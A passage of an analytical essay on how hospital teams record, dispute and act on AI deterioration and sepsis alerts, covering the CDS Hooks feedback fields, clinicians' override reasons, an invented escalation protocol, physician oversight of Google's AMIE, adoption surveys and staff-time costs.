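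The odds example shows how much conformity could matter. Suppose a flagged patient's nurse is worried, with a ratio of 3, and the physician is not, with a ratio of 0.5. If both opinions are separate from the flag and from each other, the risk is 27%. If the nurse keeps quiet because the physician outranks her, the team counts her silence as a second reassurance, also with a ratio of 0.5, and calculates 6%. The nurse at Duke who didn't disagree with unworried physicians may have been right to trust them, but none of these formulas can include an opinion she doesn't voice.

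Conformity among clinicians can also make the estimate too high. Independent concerns from a nurse and a physician about a flagged patient would imply a risk of 69%, but if the physician is only repeating the nurse's concern, the risk is still the 43% implied by the flag and the nurse's concern alone.

A team could limit both problems if each member wrote down an opinion before anyone spoke and the most senior person spoke last. This is a reasonable inference from the arithmetic, but there is little direct evidence from clinical teams using AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most concerned diagnostic interpretation and that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

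One study, *Human-AI teaming*, recorded whole teams of hospital staff working with an AI agent in a simulation and compared how higher- and lower-performing teams interacted. It couldn't establish whether those interactions caused the better performance, and it didn't test the effect of team size or task complexity. An experiment on rank would need to give similar teams identical patients and predictions, and vary only whether the nurse or the senior physician gives an opinion first.

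## Recording judgments, settling disagreements and learning from them

A nurse's separate opinion can improve a team's decision only if someone asks for it and keeps it apart from the physician's. A useful record of a shared decision needs six entries:

- the AI output as staff saw it, with the model's version and the threshold in use
- who saw it, and when
- each person's own judgment and the reason for it
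- the decision
- the name of the person responsible for carrying it out
- what happened to the patient

The version and date matter because a model's behaviour can change even when nobody edits it. Amusa and colleagues report that alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the hospital temporarily switched the model off. A log of who saw the output shows whether a physician rejected a warning or never opened it. Stanford's shared form has room for both clinicians' views, but physicians wrote little in it, so providing a suitable form is not enough to get those views recorded.

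### What present systems record

Many alerts reach clinicians through software outside the EHR. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification from an organisation that writes data standards for health care, defines how the two exchange information. The outside service returns its advice as a "card", which the EHR can display. The EHR can then send back a feedback message with these fields:

| Field | Contents | Required? |
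|---|---|---|
| card | Identifier of the card | Yes |
| outcome | "accepted" or "overridden" | Yes |
| acceptedSuggestions | Identifiers of the suggestions the user accepted | If the outcome is "accepted" |
| overrideReason | A reason from a list, a typed comment, or both | No |
| outcomeTimestamp | Date and time of the response | Yes |

The message has no field for who responded or for what later happened to the patient. Suppose a nurse accepts a card's suggestion at 10:05 and a physician overrides the same card at 10:09. The service receives two messages about one card, which look the same as if one person had changed their mind. The security token sent with each message identifies the hospital's system, not the user. The EHR's original request for advice typically includes the ID of whoever was using the record at the time, but that person may not be either of the two who responded.

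If a clinician ignores a card, the EHR sends no feedback, partly because the clinician might still act on it later. The specification also doesn't prescribe a standard list of override reasons, so two hospitals may use categories that can't be compared.

This minimal design partly reflects a lack of demand. When Cardon (2019), in *Hook-response*, asked fellow developers how a service could get data on what users did with its suggestions, one replied that an earlier feature for this had disappeared in 2018 and that he had heard no services were using it. In another developers' discussion, Lyle (2019), in *Override*, asked how to document an override and learned that each implementer would decide how to store it.

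A draft of the next version, HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, keeps the same five fields but allows optional extensions. A hospital and a software company could agree on an extension for the respondent's name and role, but another hospital's software might not be able to process it.

Imaging systems can record more about the AI output. In DICOM, the standard format for medical images, software can save its findings as a structured report that includes the algorithm's name and version. The report can also list the people who verified it. But verification applies to the whole report, so two radiologists who disagree about one finding must record their separate judgments elsewhere. A log of only the final reading would also omit the AI warnings that individual radiologists rejected in PRAIM, the German screening study.

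### How informative override reasons are

Override reasons are the most common record of why a clinician didn't follow advice, but many are useless. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. The software then asked for a reason, but about four-fifths of the overrides had no clinical reason recorded. The entry was "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "Physician Approved Override", which only restates what happened, for 43.4%.

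Physicians typed a comment for only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". About one override in a thousand therefore had an intelligible typed explanation.

A missing reason doesn't mean that the decision was bad. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. The sample deliberately included many rare types of alert, so this isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides. The figure was 59% in a smaller random sample in the pilot study, which suggests that the result depends a lot on the cases and criteria. Overrides of new drug allergy alerts were least often judged appropriate (16 of 37). A hospital that looked only at the overall override rate would miss this group, which includes some of the most dangerous decisions.

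A reason chosen from a list can be specific but hard to check. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions in primary care, 158 of which reviewers judged inappropriate. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%), but the alert log doesn't show whether the monitoring took place. Providers typed an explanation in only 18 cases, and in 6 of them they wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug.

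Comments like these show that a second person was involved in the decision, but they don't bring that person into the record. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a clinician dismissed a reminder about a flu vaccine with "defer to primary team". This may have been reasonable, but the comment wasn't sent as a message, so the primary team may never have learned that the vaccination was now up to them.

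Logged acceptance can also be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians who seemed to accept a medication alert later prescribed the same drug again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, whereas a simple log would have recorded the alert as a success.

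Comments are still worth reading, especially for finding faulty alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that kept suggesting insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians replied "patient is already on insulin", and researchers traced the repeated suggestions to an error that made the software miss some earlier doses. In another project, a program that picked out important comments helped researchers find malfunctions in 26% of alert rules.

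The number of comments makes this difficult. Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 in one year. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 and two physicians separately summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who didn't know which summaries came from the model, rated GPT-4's as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7) and about equally accurate.

The comments from Stanford's huddles were much better than those from Riyadh. Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, analysed all 778 typed entries from the pilot and excluded 153 (20%) as uninformative. They classified 357 of the rest as reasons for deterioration, most often breathing problems, and 203 as actions. Some actions were requests to correct wrong data behind the score, which a fixed list of treatments would have missed.

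Stanford's staff probably wrote more useful comments because they had just discussed the patient and the form asked about the patient's condition, not why they had dismissed an alert. But the two groups aren't directly comparable, because Stanford's staff typed a comment only when the form's checkboxes didn't fit. An entry such as "Comfort care initiated after discussion with family" also doesn't show whether the nurse and physician had agreed beforehand.

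### One patient from flag to review

The following protocol is invented, and no trial seems to have tested its time limits. Mrs Hall, 71, is on a general ward with pneumonia. The nurse and the ward physician each receive the flag with a short form, on which they estimate how likely she is to need intensive care within a day, explain why, and say what should happen next. Neither sees the other's answer until both have replied or 15 minutes have passed.

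| Time | Event | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Score passes the threshold | Score 67, model version, both recipients |
| 14:04 | Nurse answers | High risk; newly confused, needs more oxygen; wants her examined now |
| 14:09 | Physician answers | Low risk; stable when seen at 13:10; repeat measurements in four hours |
| 14:10 | Software shows both answers | Disagreement; ten minutes to settle it by phone |
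| 14:20 | They still disagree | Case goes to Dr Mensah, the senior physician on duty |
| 14:35 | Dr Mensah examines Mrs Hall | New antibiotic, blood tests, checks every 30 minutes |
| 14:40 | Dr Mensah names the person responsible | Ward physician until 20:00, then the named night doctor |
| A week later | Two colleagues review the case | No transfer; went home on day six |

Both clinicians have seen the flag, so their judgments are separate from each other but not from the model. That is a reasonable compromise when the patient may be in danger.

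The phone call comes before escalation because many disagreements come from differences in information. The physician saw Mrs Hall before she became confused. Learning about the confusion could have changed his mind, but he still wants to wait. The two original answers stay in the record even if someone changes their mind during the call.

Until the disagreement is settled, the nurse follows the more cautious of the two plans and checks Mrs Hall every half hour. Either clinician can call the rapid response team at any point without waiting for the other, because a protocol that made a worried nurse wait 20 minutes for permission would be worse than having no protocol.

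Disagreements should be escalated to a named person rather than to a role that several people share. Escalation also needs a deadline, because alerts are easy to postpone. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors answered 14.6% of blood-pressure alerts with "remind me next visit", and in a tenth of those postponements they clicked it more than once. Postponing an alert may do little harm in a clinic, but Mrs Hall can't wait for a next visit.

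Some evidence supports bringing people to the bedside quickly. Amusa and colleagues describe a sepsis alert in a surgical intensive-care unit that let nurses page a resident, a pharmacist and the charge nurse together. Time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 to 1.6 hours. The study was small and had no control group, and it doesn't show what happens when the people at the bedside disagree.

A week later, two colleagues who weren't involved check whether everyone answered in time, whether the physician lacked information that the nurse had, and whether anyone carried out the half-hourly checks. Mrs Hall recovered and went home after receiving the treatment the physician hadn't thought necessary. She might have recovered without it, so the reviewers shouldn't use her recovery to decide whether he was right.

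### When nobody answers or two models conflict

If only one clinician answers within 15 minutes, the protocol should continue without the other's answer. A "high risk" answer from either clinician goes directly to Dr Mensah. If the only answer is "low risk", the charge nurse gets a call and asks another clinician to look at the patient.

If neither answers, at 14:15 the software calls the charge nurse, who must see Mrs Hall or send someone by 14:20. If the charge nurse doesn't confirm this, the software calls Dr Mensah, then the rapid response team at 14:25. It records every missed deadline as "no answer". Recording silence as agreement or as an override would hide the actual problem, which might be that one physician was covering three wards.

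Two models may also give different answers about the same patient. A conflict should lead to these steps:

1. Check whether the models predict the same event over the same period. A high risk of deterioration and a low risk of sepsis can both be correct, because Mrs Hall might have a clot in her lungs.
2. Check the data behind each score. One model may have used an old or mistyped measurement.
3. If the conflict remains, have a clinician examine the patient before anyone dismisses the warning. The lower score shouldn't cancel the higher one automatically.
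4. Record both outputs and versions, so the hospital can later see which model tends to be right.

The hospital should also decide in advance which model triggers the protocol, based on a test on its own patients rather than on how widely each model is used. Amusa and colleagues report that one widely used sepsis model flagged 18% of all hospital patients but detected only 7% of the cases in which sepsis had gone undertreated. If the two models predict different events, the average of their scores has no clear meaning.

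### Why a correct warning can look false

Hospitals usually judge a warning by whether the predicted event happened. But a deterioration warning is meant to prompt staff to prevent the event, and when they succeed, the warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would deteriorate if nobody responded. Staff respond and prevent 80 of these deteriorations. They also call the rapid response team as a precaution for 60 patients who would have stayed well, and the hospital counts each of these calls as a deterioration.

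| | Counted as deteriorating | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| No response to the flags | 200 | 20% |
| Staff prevent 80 emergencies | 120 | 12% |
| Same, plus 60 precautionary calls | 180 | 18% |

In the second row, the model seems to have become much worse, although it flagged the same patients and 80 of them benefited. In the third row, the two distortions nearly cancel out, and a manager who saw precision fall from 20% to 18% might conclude that the flags had almost no effect.

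Retraining can turn this into a real loss of accuracy. A model retrained on the second row's data will estimate a 12% risk for patients like these, and their scores may no longer reach the threshold. Staff would then stop getting warnings about the patients they had been rescuing.

One remedy is a silent period, in which the software runs on real patients' data but nobody sees its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends it as an intermediate step for language models that grade other clinical software. Duke Regional Hospital did something similar when it logged alerts for three months to set its thresholds. Before a launch, a silent period leaves patients no worse off than ordinary care would. But the results become outdated as patients and treatments change, and it is harder to justify switching off a working system to repeat the test.

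Randomised alerts avoid that problem by comparing patients at the same time. The software shows the flag for a random half of the patients above the threshold and hides it for the rest. In the example, 20% of patients with hidden flags would deteriorate, compared with 12% of those with visible flags, not counting precautionary calls. The 20% is the model's true precision under ordinary care, and the difference of 8 percentage points is the benefit of showing the flag.

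To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a hospital would need about 330 flagged patients in each group. Stanford's two pilot wards flagged 313 stays in their first year, so they would have needed a little over two years. Staff who see some flags may also become more watchful with all patients, which would make the benefit look smaller. The CONCERN trial reduced this problem by randomising whole wards, but this usually requires more patients.

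Randomisation withholds warnings from people who might need them. This objection is strong only once good evidence shows that a warning saves lives, because until then a new alert may also do harm by distracting staff. A hospital can limit the test to patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. It should count events that don't depend on how staff responded, such as cardiac arrests, as well as rapid response calls.

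### Screens for overseeing language models

A language model can produce a whole consultation note instead of a single score, so a clinician has much more to check. Google's AMIE is a language-model system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that collects the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. It then writes a note and a draft message to the patient, and a physician reviews both later.

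The physician works on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the full conversation, the note and the draft message. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Keeping both the AI's version and the edited one shows what the physician changed. But the physician reads the AI's assessment before recording an opinion, so the screen doesn't capture an independent judgment.

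Patient actors presented 60 invented cases to the AI and to two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had conducted each interview. They accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of how good the oversight was. Independent physicians approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the AI cases. They disapproved of the rest mostly because they thought the notes needed different edits. The overseers' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13. The edits may have had other purposes, such as making the notes shorter, and specialists can reasonably disagree about them. But these results cast doubt on the idea that a physician's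 signature makes an AI consultation safe.

The researchers report that the overseers did consistently correct invented or misremembered facts. This suggests that physicians are better at catching a wrong fact than at improving a plausible diagnosis. The overseers also found the work tiring, partly because the AI's notes were long. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, acknowledge that the unfamiliar task probably made the clinicians look worse than they are.

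Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) have since tested AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 people chatted with it before an urgent appointment at a Boston hospital's primary care practice. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, but added or corrected something three times. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases. The study had no comparison group, and with 100 patients it could easily have missed a rare but serious mistake.

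Getting the output to the right people was harder. The clinic sent the treating clinician the transcript and a summary, but in 16 of their 60 survey responses (27%), clinicians reported having no chance to read either. When a resident saw the patient, only the resident received the transcript and summary, so the senior physician who had to oversee the final plan may not have known what the AI had suggested.

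Systems that involve several overseers exist outside hospitals. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. Nurse-midwives receive the questions it can't answer and vote on an answer to each. This is closer to a shared decision than the cockpit is, but it works only if the chatbot detects when it can't answer.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes another hospital tool, Scout, which searches and summarises patients' records. One health system introduced it through a randomised trial. Clinicians write their own tasks for Scout, and the software logs their use. They ran 752 different tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two tasks had completed central review for use across the organisation. The paper recommends more review for tasks that more people use. That is sensible for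 routine summaries, but a rarely used task can still harm a patient.

### Paperwork, courts and surveillance

Clinicians already spend a lot of time on documentation, and checking an AI's draft can take as long as writing one. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases about as good as their own reports but saved no time overall, because they still had to verify everything. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors revised drafted answers to patients. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text directly but introduced more errors.

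Hospitals can limit the time spent on recording by keeping full records for only a few decisions. If a nurse and a physician each spent two minutes on each of the 313 flagged stays from Stanford's first year, the total would be about 21 hours. Adding five seconds to each override in Riyadh would have taken nearly 5,900 hours over two and a half years. The software can fill in the score, version, recipients and times, so clinicians would enter only what they think and why.

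A written disagreement could also end up in court. If Mrs Hall had died, her family's lawyer would have wanted to see the nurse's entry at 14:04. Fear of this could lead clinicians to call every patient high risk, which would make their answers worthless. But a physician who wrote down a sensible reason at the time is in a better position than one who has to reconstruct it years later. Staff need to know how far the law protects such records before they start writing them.

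Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer, because a record that names the responsible person can also be used to rank people. Such rankings would be unpopular and unfair. A nurse whose warnings prevent many emergencies would seem to raise many false alarms, and a physician who looks after the sickest patients would have the worst results. More people also tend to gain access to logs over time. Scout's logs, for example, are used both for clinicians' own reviews and for reports to executives.

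A hospital could let reviewers see names only for the case they are reviewing and give managers totals for whole wards. On a small ward, though, everyone may still know who was on duty. Staff would have good reason to distrust the arrangement unless the hospital agreed with them in advance who could open the records and logged every time someone did.

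## How rare these tools are, and the practical reasons

Few hospitals seem to have a shared coordination tool, so few have had to decide who may open such records. Nobody appears to have counted these tools. Some related arrangements, such as tumour boards and the double reading of mammograms, are common, but hospitals had both before they had AI. Combining an AI output with a required discussion seems to be rare, at least on wards.

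### What the surveys measure

The best figures on AI in American hospitals come from a regular survey by the American Hospital Association. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI in 2025.

ONC, the federal office for health information technology, used earlier rounds of the same survey to study predictive AI built into the EHR. The share of hospitals using it rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict risks for inpatients. Roughly two-thirds of American hospitals therefore already have the kind of prediction that a ward team could discuss, but the share varies a lot:

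| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Large | 96% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Uses the leading EHR vendor | 90% |
| Uses another EHR vendor | 50% |

Only about half of hospitals answer the survey (2,253 of 4,376 in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but the estimates would still be too high if hospitals with little AI were less likely to reply. The estimates also cover only the United States, so they can't be applied to countries such as Canada, Sweden or Germany.

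None of these figures measures teamwork. The American Hospital Association's 2026 questionnaire (2026) asks whether a sepsis algorithm is in routine use. It doesn't ask who receives the warning, whether they have to discuss it or whether anyone records their views. The closest item is about AI that summarises charts for nurse handovers. The association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has the same gap, so neither survey can distinguish a hospital with a huddle like Stanford's from one where everybody dismisses a pop-up warning.

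The claim that shared tools are rare is an inference from the small number of published cases. Kosmidis and colleagues found only one workflow with a nurse-physician huddle among ten evaluations. Hsu and colleagues give an opinion, not a count, when they call the use of AI to organise clinical work "largely untapped". Published cases could easily miss local tools, because half of the hospitals with predictive AI used at least one model they had developed themselves, and a hospital that adds a huddle to its own model has little reason to write a paper about it.

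Company surveys suggest that many organisations are still working to fit AI predictions into individual clinicians' work. In Arcadia's *New Survey* (2026), 14% of 281 healthcare leaders at a trade conference said that AI insights were fully integrated at key decision points. In Black Book Research's *Black Book Poll Finds AI Has Entered the EHR* (2026), 16% of 507 respondents had deployed AI-assisted decision support. These polls used different questions from the national survey, and Arcadia sells software for the problem it describes. Still, hospitals that haven't taken this step are unlikely to have made predictions part of a team's work.

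### Products for one user

Most decision support is designed for a single user. This is true of both the "Five Rights" rule and the blocking pop-up, which Amusa and colleagues found to be the most common format. Hospitals also have good reasons to buy single-user products, since one person can try them alone and notice within days whether they help.

Ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note, is the clearest example. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy* describes a comparison of three such products that MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, ran with about 550 physicians and other clinicians. The share with at least one symptom of burnout fell from 60% before they used the software to 16% afterwards. The article mentions no control group, and volunteers may be unusually keen on new software,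 but a result like that makes a purchase easy to defend. In Black Book's poll, 43% of respondents had deployed or were piloting ambient documentation.

A shared tool is harder to try out than one a clinician can use alone. If one physician adopts a huddle form and the nurses don't, the form has no effect. The hospital has to persuade a whole ward before anyone can see a benefit, and this takes longer where rank makes nurses hesitant to call physicians, as it did at Duke.

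This explanation comes close to restating the problem, though. Companies would probably build team products if hospitals asked for them, and the stroke app shows that they can.

### EHR vendors and the screen

A prediction is of little use on a ward unless it appears where clinicians already work, usually the EHR. A few companies control the EHR market. TechTarget's *ONC issues final data brief on EHR adoption, highlights market consolidation* reports that three developers supplied four in five American hospitals in 2024, and Epic alone supplied half. In 2010 the leading vendor had 23% of the market.

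EHR vendors also supply much of the AI. ONC found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their EHR developer, while 52% used models from other companies. If the vendor's standard product is a score with an alert to one person, many hospitals will end up with that arrangement without choosing it.

TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl* describes a 2026 survey of more than 60 technology leaders at medium and large health systems, 74% of whom said that depending on their EHR vendor's plans for AI was holding them back. Buying from other vendors is also difficult. In the survey, 69% named managing and integrating vendors as a top obstacle, and only 4% had enough IT staff to keep up with that work. Joseph Sanford, who leads clinical informatics at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, explained why hospitals try the EHR's features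 first: "You have to start with what you have already paid for."

Hospitals can also stop using an outside product after buying it. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that health systems were dropping AI tools that Epic had made redundant. A small company that wanted to sell a shared huddle form would have to consider that Epic might add one to its own software.

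In Carta Healthcare's *92% of Healthcare Leaders Won't Trust AI at Scale* (2026), another company survey, the most common barrier to adoption was difficulty with EHR integration, cited by 44% of respondents, while 26% cited clinicians' trust. But executives may underestimate distrust. In Black Book's poll, only 13% of respondents said that clinicians had high trust in AI recommendations and acted on them.

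Despite the vendors' control, others can add some tools to the EHR. Stanford built its shared form inside Epic's software, using Epic's model, and the CONCERN team added an icon to the records of four hospitals. An outside service can also send advice to the EHR through the CDS Hooks standard. But a hospital needs skilled staff to build anything beyond the standard alert, and then has to maintain it through every software update.

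### Finding the right nurse and physician

An alert to "the care team" has to reach particular people's phones, so the software must know who is looking after the patient at that moment. Hsu and colleagues point out that a patient's care is often spread across units and shifts. A five-day stay spans ten 12-hour nursing shifts, and the physician also changes at night and at weekends.

Small errors in the staff list add up when an alert needs two recipients. Suppose the list names the right nurse 95% of the time and the right physician 90% of the time, and the errors are unrelated. Both alerts then reach the right person in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.90). With 2,070 flagged stays a year, about 300 would start with at least one alert sent to the wrong phone. A clinician who did receive the alert might assume that the other already knew. Singh and colleagues suspected this problem when two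 clinicians received the same scan result.

Hospitals can avoid some of this by alerting a role instead of a named person. A charge nurse's phone stays on the ward whoever is carrying it, and Duke Raleigh's alert goes to a rounding nurse, who then finds the physician. Hsu and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach, in which AI would identify which specialist a patient needs and send that person a summary. It might even choose the best person within a specialty, based on earlier results. But they note that it would need current information on clinicians' availability, so it would depend on the same staff lists.

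There is less direct evidence for this obstacle than for EHR vendors' control. No national figures on misdirected AI alerts appear to exist, and the evidence consists of individual examples, such as the medication alert that reached physicians before the pharmacist had finished.

### Testing and redesign at each hospital

A model that works at one hospital may do worse at another, so hospitals should test it on their own patients. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI told ONC that they had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 74% had evaluated some for bias.

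A study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* gives much lower figures than ONC's. According to Healthcare Dive, it found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of these tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. ONC's headline figures are probably higher because they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. In 2023, 63% of hospitals told ONC that they had tested all or most models for accuracy, and 44% for bias, which is very close to Nong's result. By 2024, these shares had risen to 71% and 57%.

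McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, notes that many hospitals also use such models for billing and scheduling, so the percentages don't refer only to clinical warnings. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test the models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong's team gave for why hospitals skip a thorough evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical capacity and no financial incentive. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

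Size matters even when a hospital is willing. To measure a precision of 20% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 246 flagged patients:

1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

If the model flags about 10% of admissions, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year will have enough patients in six weeks, while one with 2,000 will need about 14 months. Using old records can shorten the wait, but it can't show whether nurses and physicians will talk to each other.

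That last part is specific to shared tools. A hospital can install another hospital's model with some adjustment, but it has to work out for itself who receives the flag, who calls whom and what happens at night. Published accounts often give little help. Amusa and colleagues found that they tend to leave out thresholds, update intervals and descriptions of the screen. Most also come from large academic hospitals in rich countries. Duke spent 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, nearly four years of full-time work, and a small hospital copying the programme would have to repeat at least some of that.

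### What the staff time costs

Stanford's pilot wards flagged 313 of 3,022 hospital stays, or 10.4%. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year has the same rate, and that each flagged stay leads to one ten-minute huddle between two people:

20,000 × 10.4% ≈ 2,070 flagged stays

2,070 × 2 people × 10 minutes ≈ 690 staff hours a year

A full-time job is about 2,080 paid hours a year, so the huddles take up a third of one. A go-between takes far more staff time, because someone has to be on duty even when there are no flags. Filling one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year (24 × 365), or 4.2 full-time jobs before adding cover for holidays and sick leave.

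The huddle figure is too low, however, because some patients trigger several flags. Duke's newer deterioration alert sent an average of 2.76 pages per flagged stay. The two clinicians also need time to find each other and return to their work.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One huddle per flagged stay | Two people, ten minutes | 690 |
| One huddle per flag | 2.76 flags per stay | 1,900 |
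| One huddle per flag, with interruptions | Five extra minutes per person | 2,860 |
| One go-between post | Staffed day and night | 8,760 |

Duke's alert covers sicker patients than those on an ordinary ward, so 2.76 is probably somewhat high. But the table leaves out training, software maintenance, and the treatment that follows a huddle. Training 500 staff for an hour each would add 500 hours in the first year, and training new employees would add more in later years.

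Even in the third row, huddles take less than one and a half jobs' worth of staff time in a fairly large hospital, which seems too little to explain why they are rare. How the time is spread may matter more. If the hospital has 20 wards, 2,070 huddles a year come to one per ward every three or four days. Individual nurses might go weeks without one and forget the procedure, and each huddle still interrupts a busy shift.

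The staffing hours required better explain why go-betweens are scarce, though hospitals can share the post, as Kaiser's do. Thirteen hospitals of this size could split it for about 670 hours each, roughly as many hours as the basic huddles take. The nurse would get about three flags an hour, leaving just under 20 minutes for each. That might be manageable on average, but flags don't arrive evenly, and the hospitals would still need someone to go to the bedside.

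All of this depends on flags being fairly uncommon. In one year, Duke's earlier warning score produced 175,357 alerts while the two hospitals treated 42,920 patients, or about four alerts per patient. A ten-minute huddle for two people after every alert would have taken more than 58,000 staff hours, or 28 full-time jobs.

Duke was not unusual. Amusa and colleagues cite other studies with override rates of 49% to 96% and say that some hospitals switched their alerts off. A hospital with that many alerts would have to cut them drastically before it could ask anyone to discuss them.

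### Who pays and who gains

A huddle takes time from ward nurses and physicians. If it prevents an emergency, the intensive-care unit has one fewer patient and the hospital may save money, but the ward's budget doesn't grow. A ward manager who looks only at the ward's own figures will see the expense of staff time but not any savings elsewhere in the hospital.

The hospital's leaders could correct this, since they see the whole budget. But they are under pressure to show that AI saves money. Michelle Stansbury, a technology executive at Houston Methodist in Texas, told Becker's that it was "not right overall to add cost to the organization, or add processes". A mandatory huddle adds a process. Her hospital once ran about 25 AI pilots at the same time and has since become more selective.

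Savings from shared work are also hard to trace. Becker's Hospital Review's *Data-driven AI in action* reports on a discussion among health-system leaders, sponsored by the company Optum. Few of their organisations had been able to show clear savings from AI, and when several projects ran at once, it was hard to credit any one tool. Savings from a huddle are especially hard to show because they come from emergencies that didn't happen.

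In many organisations it isn't clear who would make the decision. Carta found that 26% had no clear owner for their AI strategy, and 37% named a lack of executive sponsorship or budget as a barrier. In Black Book's poll, 35% still funded AI informally or case by case. Without a regular budget, a project that needs money from nursing, medicine and IT has to persuade each of them separately.

Money for AI in general is not scarce. TechTarget cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that healthcare spending on AI nearly tripled to $1.4 billion in 2025. But *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that chief medical and nursing officers say investment is outpacing strategic discipline. *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make* (Dyrda, 2026) describes recurring strategic failures that clinical leaders believe put patient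 safety and the return on investment at risk. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) quotes a Google Cloud executive's warning that unpredictable costs and technical complexity could keep hospitals from expanding their pilots. Google sells some of the alternatives, so its executive has more reason to exaggerate than the clinical leaders do.

A participant in the Optum discussion described a case in which shared work brought in more money than it cost, without new overheads. A health system used AI to find possible lung nodules that scans had picked up by chance. A specially trained nurse saw each patient within a day and referred them to the cancer service if further tests confirmed the concern. The AI output started a handover between several professionals, and the hospital could bill for the care that followed.

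A discussion can also fail because the team has no help to offer the patient. At Duke, staff used a worklist from Epic's model to discuss patients at high risk of readmission with case managers. Amusa and colleagues report that help was feasible for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges. In such cases, a hospital might do better to spend its money on providing help than on more discussion.

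### Few trials

A cautious hospital could reasonably wait for better evidence. CONCERN's large randomised trial didn't include a huddle, Stanford's study wasn't randomised, and Kaiser tested its go-betweens only as part of a package. Amusa and colleagues also list a stepped-wedge trial of a digital early warning score on ordinary wards, which found no change in intensive-care admissions, length of stay or deaths.

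But hospitals don't usually wait for trials before adopting a tool. They have described hundreds of sepsis models, and only about a tenth of clinical prediction models get tested outside the place that developed them. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Deterioration Index, which did worse than a simple points-based score in the comparison at Yale. The lack of trials hasn't stopped hospitals from adopting alerts for single users, so it can't be the main reason shared tools are rare.

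### Which reasons hold up

A good explanation should account for why some arrangements spread and others didn't. The table ranks the reasons by how strong the evidence is that each obstacle exists, and shows whether each reason fits what happened with stroke alerts, AI in breast screening and ordinary ward alerts.

| Reason | Evidence that the obstacle exists | Fit with what spread |
|---|---|---|
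| EHR vendors' control | Strong: national market data and several surveys | Good: the stroke app runs on phones, outside the EHR |
| Local testing and redesign | Strong: national surveys and Duke's staff hours | Partial: ordinary alerts need testing too |
| Few trials | Strong: published evaluations | Poor: ordinary alerts spread without them |
| Products for one user | Moderate: reviews of deployed models | Good, but nearly circular |
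| No budget owner gains | Moderate: company surveys and executives' remarks | Very good: screening saves readings, and stroke software earned a Medicare payment |
| Finding the right people | Weak: individual cases | Good: stroke teams and screening panels have fixed members or rosters |

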